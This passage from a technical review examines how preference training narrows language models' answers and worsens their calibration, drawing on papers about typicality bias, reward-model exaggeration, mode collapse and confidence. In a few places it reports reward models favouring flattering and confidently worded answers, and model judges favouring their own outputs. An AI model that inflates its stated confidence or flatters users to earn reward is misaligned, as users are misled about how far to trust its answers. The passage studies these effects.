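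These results are weaker evidence because the comparison did not hold correctness constant. If good answers tend to be more probable, raters who care only about quality will produce the same pattern. Also, only two of the four datasets, a set of summaries and HelpSteer's successor HelpSteer2, consist of human judgments. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback, and the fourth dataset mixes sources.

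### What equal correctness leaves out

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. HelpSteer's guidelines describe a coherent answer as one that is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition, and a rater who finds such an answer more helpful is rating properly. Coherence scores correlated with helpfulness scores at 0.63, but the test adjusts only for correctness, not coherence.

The omission of coherence is especially problematic because Wang and colleagues measured it with much the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues use for typicality. Wang and colleagues scored the coherence of their finished models' answers by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. Low perplexity therefore means that a base model assigns the text high probability. This could plausibly indicate either coherence or typicality, and the regression cannot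 separate the two.

Judging by HelpSteer's figures, coherence is probably not the whole explanation. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it alone accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%, though noise in the scores could hide some of coherence's influence.

Inaccurate correctness scores may be a bigger problem. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one person rated each HelpSteer answer. When Nvidia began collecting the successor data set with several raters per answer, the raters' initial agreement on correctness was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many pairs of HelpSteer answers with equal correctness scores were therefore probably not equally correct. If a large base model gives true statements somewhat higher probabilities than false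 ones, its probabilities could help predict helpfulness by reflecting errors that the correctness scores missed.

Choosing pairs with equal correctness scores could also make the bias look smaller than it is. If fluent text seems truer, familiarity will have raised some of those scores too.

HelpSteer2 would allow a better test. At least three people rated each answer, and agreement on correctness reached 0.79 after Nvidia improved the process and filtered the ratings. Zhang and colleagues used this data set only in their simpler comparison, although it has the correctness scores needed for the stricter one. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, which leaves about 11% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained, compared with 27% in HelpSteer. Familiarity may well still matter there, but less variation is left for it to explain.

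### Typical wording and typical content

"Bananas are yellow" and "The hue exhibited by bananas is yellow" make the same claim, but a base model assigns the first a much higher probability. A rater who prefers the first is showing a preference for plain wording, which isn't evidence that they prefer common facts, events or objects. HelpSteer answers average about 500 characters, and most of the tokens in a paragraph that long carry grammar and phrasing. An average over all of them probably measures typical wording more than typical content.

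A preference for ordinary wording does not necessarily change which colours, jobs or accidents a model treats as common. This distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know why a model keeps telling the same joke.

A base model's probabilities can also differ from what people find familiar. People write about green bananas more often than yellow ones, even though they mostly see yellow ones in shops. Zhang and colleagues assume that such differences are small when they use a base model's probabilities to represent familiarity. That assumption is reasonable for phrasing, which people also learn from language, but poor wherever reporting bias is strong.

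### Association and cause

The regression shows that familiar text and high ratings go together, but not how raters would respond if only familiarity changed. Research on brands has the same limitation. *BRAND*, a database of ratings, reports a correlation of 0.73 between familiarity with a brand and liking it, and interprets this as support for the mere-exposure effect. But people also buy more of what they like, and good products become well known.

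A controlled experiment would need versions of the same answer that differ only in familiarity. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, differences caused by rewriting itself should largely cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

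Their results show that ordinary preference data can be misleading about a single feature, because the feature comes with others and raters respond to the whole answer. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference data set, when only one answer in a pair had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The association between jargon and human preference was lower in the controlled pairs. Answers with list formatting won 65.5% of such comparisons in Skywork, and the association between lists and human preference was substantially higher in the controlled pairs.

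Jargon is the closest of the five to unfamiliar wording, so the lower figure slightly supports typicality bias. But jargon also makes answers harder to understand, which is a legitimate reason to reject them. A direct test would compare equally clear answers with common and uncommon content, and perhaps warn raters about the bias. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) included such a warning in a test with images. Raters had to judge only which image matched a description, and the instructions told them not to favour an image for being common or prototypical unless the description required it. Most pairs of raters reached moderate to substantial agreement.

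### Whether reward models copy or exaggerate raters' tastes

Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect if reward models exaggerate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork with their controlled pairs. On average across the five features, people mildly preferred text with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model fairly strongly favored text with more of it (+0.36). Models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across all the features, and the reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

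Reward models disagreed with human preferences on list formatting only about 15% of the time, and they favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. Commercial chatbots used as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The reward models therefore exaggerated a preference only relative to their training data. A small tilt toward jargon in Skywork became a strong preference in the models, but the people who judged the controlled pairs did not share it. Those people had not labelled the training data, and three judgments per pair are a noisy standard. But the training data clearly contributed. Further training on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

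Familiarity was not among the five features, so these figures don't measure how much reward models exaggerate any preference raters have for it. The figures still make exaggeration plausible, because a reward model can use as a shortcut any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. Familiarity is especially easy to use because developers usually build reward models from language models, which already compute how probable a text is.

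The reward model may favour common text without learning this from raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent English words tended to get higher scores. The association was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst".

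Positive words are also more common in English, which could explain part of this. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers still found the association in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The result for "worst" is the most informative, because a general preference for pleasant words cannot produce it. Christian and colleagues suggest that the base model's preference for common words carries over into the reward model built from it.

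A later experiment makes such leakage more credible, though it concerned values instead of word frequency. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way, and the difference between the reward models persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data. If a preference for familiar text also comes from the underlying language model, recruiting less biased raters would remove only part of that preference.

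### When the rater is a language model

Much recent preference data comes from language models, which may favor familiar text more than people do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They grouped the pairs of answers by difference in perplexity and recorded how often people and models chose each answer. Four of the six models in the main comparison responded more strongly to low perplexity than people did, as did the newer Llama models they tested later.

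Wataoka and colleagues concluded that models overrate their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the reason. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still favoured their own answers among the texts they found most predictable, clearly on coding tasks and barely on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a model judge pairs of answers in different languages and found that the difference in perplexity correlated with the model's preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4.

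### Expected text and accurate frequencies

Suppose a story mentions a banana and either green or yellow would fit. The invented base model from earlier gave green 50% and yellow 40%. With an α of 0.57 and one-word answers, the reward equation predicts that raters will choose green over yellow about 53% of the time. But real raters probably find yellow more familiar, so a preference for the familiar would favour yellow. The two predictions differ because reporting bias has made the rarer colour more probable in text.

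Raters and base models probably have similar expectations about plane crashes, because most people know about crashes only from news and films. Raters' expectations of a story about a flight may therefore be as distorted as a base model's. Rewarding stories that match those expectations would then strengthen the bias the model learned from text.

Even when raters' experience reflects how common yellow bananas are, the reward model learns only how many raters prefer text about yellow bananas to text about green ones. Preference training could correctly make "yellow" the model's most likely answer but give that answer a probability unrelated to the share of bananas that are yellow.

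## How preference training concentrates answers on a few

The preference training objective by itself concentrates a model's answers on a few, and raters' preference for familiar text concentrates them further. However, experiments on models saved at each stage of training show that much of the concentration happens earlier, during instruction tuning.

### The policy that training aims for

Lambert's solution to the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, is

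π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

To see why it is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, J, into

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So π* is the only optimal policy.

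Real training usually stops before it gets there, so percentages from this formula describe where training is heading rather than what a finished model will do.

### What a taste for familiar text adds

Zhang and colleagues put their reward equation, in which familiarity adds α · log π_ref(y) to an answer's true quality, into this formula. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

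where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". Among equally good answers the exponential factor cancels. What remains is the reference model's probabilities raised to a power above one, which is sharpening.

A reference model might give three equally good answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. Entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.54. The trained model gives the third answer only about once in 250 attempts, even though it is as good as the other two.

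Sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third would have the same effect. Raising the temperature after training doesn't cleanly reverse it, because software applies the temperature to one token at a time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it often gave the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but some of them broke down into strings of non-words.

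The exponent of 3 is only an illustration. Dividing the published α of 0.57 by a typical β of 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7, but that α is a weight per token, and the formula uses a weight for the whole answer. Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each and one of them averages 0.3 more in log-probability per token. At a β of 0.1, applying the published α to the per-token average multiplies that answer's odds by about 5.5. Applying it to the whole answer's log-probability would multiply them by e^171. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a developer's reward model may use a different scale from the one on which Zhang and colleagues estimated α. Their derivation establishes the direction of the effect, but these numbers are not enough to calculate its size.

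### Small majorities become large ones

Typicality bias is not necessary for concentration. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores A higher by log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy divides that difference by β before taking the exponential, so the raters' odds go up to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues state the result as

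π*(A) ∝ π_ref(A) · p^(1/β),

and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to a reference model that gives A and B equal probability.

| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A 60% majority therefore becomes nearly unanimous at a β of 0.1. Errors in the reward model also concentrate answers. If it mistakenly scores one of two equally good answers 0.3 higher, the odds in favor of that answer become 20 to 1 at the same β.

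Whether this is bad depends on why raters disagree, and the comparisons look the same whether some raters made mistakes or had different tastes. If one answer really is better and 40% of raters missed it, a model that gives that answer 98% of the time has usefully corrected their mistakes, but if the 40% have different tastes, the model has stopped serving them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data set they used for training, and that much of this disagreement was probably noise.

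*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the best policy to give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty and β = 1, the reference model's bias carries over, because its odds are multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model favours A by 9 to 1 and raters favour B by 3 to 2, the trained model still favours A by 6 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences nearly disappear, *preference collapse*.

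Xiao and colleagues looked for this in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, by drawing two answers to each request and comparing their probabilities under the reference model. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, although the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. That makes the measurement weak evidence about content. A model can often write long answers even if each one is billions of times less probable than a particular short answer, because there are so many possible long answers.

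Both groups blame the KL penalty. It does two jobs at once, because

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y),

where H is entropy. The entropy term rewards variety, and the remaining term rewards answers that the reference model finds probable. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own weight. With a weight of 1 on entropy and 0 on the other term, a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split in the model's answers. They got the best results somewhere between this setting and standard training, because quality fell as they gave more weight to entropy.

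Blaming the penalty is still a little odd, given that removing it altogether makes the concentration worse.

### The pull of average reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising average reward. They study a very simple learner that picks one of several fixed answers and receives a reward for it. Training nudges the probabilities in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. The odds between two answers i and j then change at the rate

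d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where a, the *advantage*, is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Each answer's advantage counts in proportion to how often the learner already gives that answer.

Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn 1, while C is wrong and earns 0, and the learner gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A's probability therefore rises faster than B's, although both are correct, and as the gap widens, A's next gain is even larger relative to B's.

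Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable in this setting, even among equally good answers, but the formula supports a slightly weaker claim. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change, so the drift requires some worse answers. It also slows as the learner stops giving the worse answers. A language model is a much more complicated learner, because changing the probability of one answer changes those of others.

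Their experiments show the drift. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, settled mostly on one region despite an entropy bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the algorithm covered all four.

A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, though perhaps not how training moves towards it. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) reason that the optimal policy under this penalty keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so any narrowing among those answers must come from the way optimisation proceeds. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both whenever β, the weight on the penalty, was above zero.

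The same researchers found that with a newer method, *self-distillation* with sampled demonstrations, even the best policy is sharper than the starting one. The model is given one of its own correct answers and then acts as teacher for its other attempts. Common answers are more likely to be sampled as the demonstration, and the teacher favours attempts that resemble it. In the toy problem, this method collapsed onto one region at every value of β.

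### What a KL penalty guarantees

Some researchers regard the KL penalty as a safeguard against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, under a KL penalty, a model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is correct. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential. Both factors are always positive, so every answer has a probability above zero.

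But a probability above zero can be negligible. Although 20% of raters prefer B in the bottom row of the table above, at a β of 0.1 the model gives B about once in a million attempts, so practically no user will ever see it.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a large enough reward gap between the best problem-solving strategy and the runner-up, relative to β, pushes the probability of using any other strategy below any chosen level. If the reference model uses two strategies equally often, a gap of 4.6 times β gives the better one 99% of the probability. At a β of 0.1, that gap is 0.46 points of reward, which corresponds to only 61% of raters preferring the better strategy.

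The penalty preserves variety among answers that earn exactly the same reward, and a large β also preserves some of it among answers with different rewards. But human preferences and imperfect reward models seldom produce exact ties, and developers keep β small because they want the model to change.

### Which stage narrows the answers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three came from stages of the open Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's Llama Instruct. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7 and deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much or more. Of these, the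 version with only instruction tuning deviated least.

The base models also answered 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Sharpening would produce this pattern. But people asked for a random number also tend to say 7, so the example answers or the raters could have contributed directly to the preference for 7.

West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move, so a predictable model would lose. In hide and seek, the model chose among seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly unpredictable player would score 0 at rock paper scissors and 71.4 at hide and seek.

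| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, through DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Both instruction tuning and DPO made the models more predictable. Instruction tuning had the larger effect in hide and seek, and DPO had the larger effect in rock paper scissors. Larger models did not reliably do better. The larger Tülu models did better in the games than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama Instruct did worse, and every 70-billion-parameter model spread its numbers less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

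These tasks explicitly call for unpredictability, which makes the failures unambiguous but also unusual. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used ordinary requests with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They collected ten answers per request and measured how poorly a separate base model predicted the last answer when given the other nine. They then multiplied this by a coherence score so that gibberish would not count as variety.

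On one set of requests, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after instruction tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Instruction tuning accounted for about three quarters of the drop. On a second set, chosen to allow many different answers, it accounted for a little under two thirds and DPO for about a third. The researchers had preregistered their predictions that instruction tuning and DPO would each reduce variety. They expected DPO to do so because of typicality bias, but the drop would look the same if small majorities had caused it.

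In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) describe earlier studies that disagreed about which training stage reduces variety. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same request and across requests. Later researchers attributed the loss to DPO, the reward step or instruction tuning, depending on the task. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method.

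They tested thirteen versions of OLMo 3 7B on fifteen tasks and drew sixteen answers per request. Their main measure was the average distance between answers in an *embedding*, a representation that places texts with similar meanings close together. The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three stages with different data, while the Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's.

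| OLMo 3 line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, and nearly all the variety it lost was lost at that stage. DPO then removed little more. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, kept more variety through instruction tuning and lost much more to DPO than Think did. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's instruction tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, but that makes it more striking that broader examples brought back some of the variety.

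The Zero models cast doubt on the claim that maximising average reward inevitably causes collapse, because they were trained without a KL penalty and still kept 93% of the base model's variety. Training may have ended before the drift had gone far. The Zero models were also much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

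Embedding distance is a rough measure of variety. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, while a sentence-by-sentence comparison correlated at 0.61. Khoriaty and colleagues used a very different measure on an earlier model and also found the largest loss of variety at instruction tuning, so the main result probably doesn't depend on embeddings.

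How much preference training narrows a model's answers depends on the training recipe. In *The Alignment Tax*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) measured how often ten answers to a question all fell into one group. In one chain of models, this happened for 1.5% of questions after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO, but for only 0.5% in a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the narrowing seems to happen at whichever stage first introduces narrow data or a strong preference.

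Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more. They compared fifteen open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026, and collected at least thirty answers per request. Among answers from the same model, 22 of 25 measures of content, wording and layout changed significantly, and 17 of those moved toward more repetition. Models from different families grew less alike on most measures. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend can't be attributed to preference training alone.

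### How much of the lost variety was useful

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this and a change in the form of the answers explain most of the apparent loss of variety after post-training. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers per question. On the controversial questions, the average share of word stems that two answers had in common rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But average length also rose from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's helpfulness ratings rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

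The researchers then checked whether the chat model's answers had lost useful material. Base-model answers that contained something the chat model's answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and helpful base-model answers mostly repeated what the chat model covered. Similarly, on the controversial questions, the base model typically answered either yes or no, and its answer varied between attempts. The chat model usually presented both sides, and did so on nearly every attempt. Lake and colleagues call this a move from *distributional pluralism*, where variety appears across answers, to *Overton pluralism*, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

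This is a good explanation for questions that allow a long answer. Someone who asks only once whether a disputed claim is true is better off hearing both sides than one side chosen at random. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, and because longer texts tend to share more words regardless of topic. More importantly, the explanation can't cover requests for a single item, such as a random number, because one number can't combine several and 7 is no better an answer than 4.

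Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the loss on one programming test but little of it on the instruction-following test.

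Some of the missing variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for several answers with a probability for each recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. In their explanation, the model still gives its most likely reply, but the most likely reply to such a request is a spread of answers. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone, but they tried only one. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and variety didn't return.

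The tradeoff between quality and variety is clearest in stories. A language model judged the finished Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven different ones, while sixteen from the finished models were equivalent to fewer than three.

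## What happens to a model's confidence in its answers

When a question has a single right answer, researchers often treat the probability a model gives to its answer as its confidence. Training that concentrates a model's answers on a few would then also raise its confidence. Answer calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct, and it gets worse unless accuracy rises as much as confidence. Most studies since 2022 have found that calibration does get worse, but they disagree about which training stage is responsible and whether asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage avoids the problem.

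### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options and the model only had to pick a letter, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Larger models were better calibrated, and including solved examples in the prompt also improved calibration. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

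In a brief side experiment, the researchers tested versions of these models trained with RLHF. Calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report did not analyse how the probabilities had shifted. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models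 that are much smaller than the leading ones.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied commercial models whose token probabilities were mostly unavailable. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They compared this with a probability that the model stated alongside its answer. In one version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they used the guess it rated most probable. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for perfect calibration.

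| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Agreement, after adjusting the temperature | Stated probability, one guess | Stated probability, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its agreement rates, and on the two harder sets they improved further when the model had to consider alternatives. Results for other models were less consistent. On science questions, a single stated probability was worse than the agreement rate for both Claude 1 and Claude 2. For Llama 2 70B Chat, stating a probability cut calibration error on trivia from 0.151 to 0.071, but the stated probabilities were less useful for identifying correct answers.

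### What a temperature can repair

On a question with two options, a temperature of T raises the odds of the favoured option to the power 1/T. At T = 2.5, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%. If the answers a model gives with 99% confidence are right 86% of the time, this adjustment makes them well calibrated. If preference training only sharpened the base model's probabilities over the options, a temperature adjustment could reverse it exactly, which may be why one temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues.

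But the adjustment doesn't change which option is most probable, so the model makes the same mistakes. With two options per question, it also doesn't change how the model's answers rank by confidence, and with more options the ranking usually changes little. If a right answer and a wrong one both start at 99% confidence, both end up at 86%, and a user still cannot tell which to check.

Researchers use *AUROC* to measure how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Adjusting the temperature can restore useful confidence only if training has preserved the ranking.

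There is some evidence that tuning makes a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether its answer is right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested how well the spread of meanings among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also took errors that tuned models had made with at least 95% confidence and sampled ten more answers to each question, and 68% of the errors came back unchanged.

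However, sampling is a coarse way to detect an ordering, and token probabilities may preserve differences that it hides. Confidences of 99.9% and 99.99% will both nearly always produce ten identical answers, but at a temperature of 2.5 they become 94% and 98%. The coarseness of sampling probably also limited the temperature repair for GPT-4, because ten identical answers give an estimated confidence of 100%, which no temperature changes.

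### Recent comparisons of base and tuned models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each tuned model was run with and without its *chat template*, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

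| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 68.1% to 71.8%, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points, roughly tripling it. The template added another 2.7 points to the error. Tuning did less harm to the larger model in each family.

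The template may matter more for extreme confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues counted the wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence on 22,267 factual questions. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave 18. The tuned version gave 637 with its template and 108 without it. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to the changed weights, but for this model most of the increase disappeared without the template.

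Instruction tuning can raise a model's confidence without improving its accuracy. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned three base models on examples in widely used languages and tested them on translated questions. Across the 42 languages of one test, calibration error rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.051 to between 0.185 and 0.317 for Gemma 2 2B, depending on the tuning examples. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change.

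The exception was Mistral 7B on a second test covering 29 languages, where calibration error fell from 0.150 to about 0.13. The base model was poorly calibrated, and tuning made it noticeably more accurate; higher confidence does not worsen calibration if accuracy rises to match.

### Whether a stated percentage is more reliable

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly about their confidence, and their results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues. With the chat template, the average error was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True), a method that asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to "true". Stated percentages had a higher error than P(True) in all six tuned models.

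Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the studies were designed. Tian and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in answers it had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, although three were wrong, and asked how confident it was. A model that reports high confidence in any answer presented as its own will do very badly on this test. The confidences for the four options should sum to 100%, but the average sum ranged from 198% to 315% across the methods.

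When the researchers put the same answers in the user's message, confidence fell and calibration improved. The average error dropped by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for verbal ratings such as "very high". GPT-5.2, a more capable commercial model, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. So developers can get a somewhat better confidence estimate by putting a model's answer in the user's message, without retraining the model.

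Tuning also made the models' stated percentages less well calibrated, and Wagner and Abend's objection cannot account for this. But the base models were still very poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.39, so they are not a good standard for this skill.

Preference training can directly reward models for stating high percentages. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested favoured answers that expressed high confidence, to varying degrees. A language model trained against such a reward model can get a higher reward by writing "95%" instead of "60%" without becoming more accurate.

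### Which stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute worse calibration to instruction tuning in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They instruction-tuned the original LLaMA 7B for three passes over a set of examples and measured its calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Calibration generally got worse, and it usually worsened further with more passes. When they then added RLHF, they found no significant further decline.

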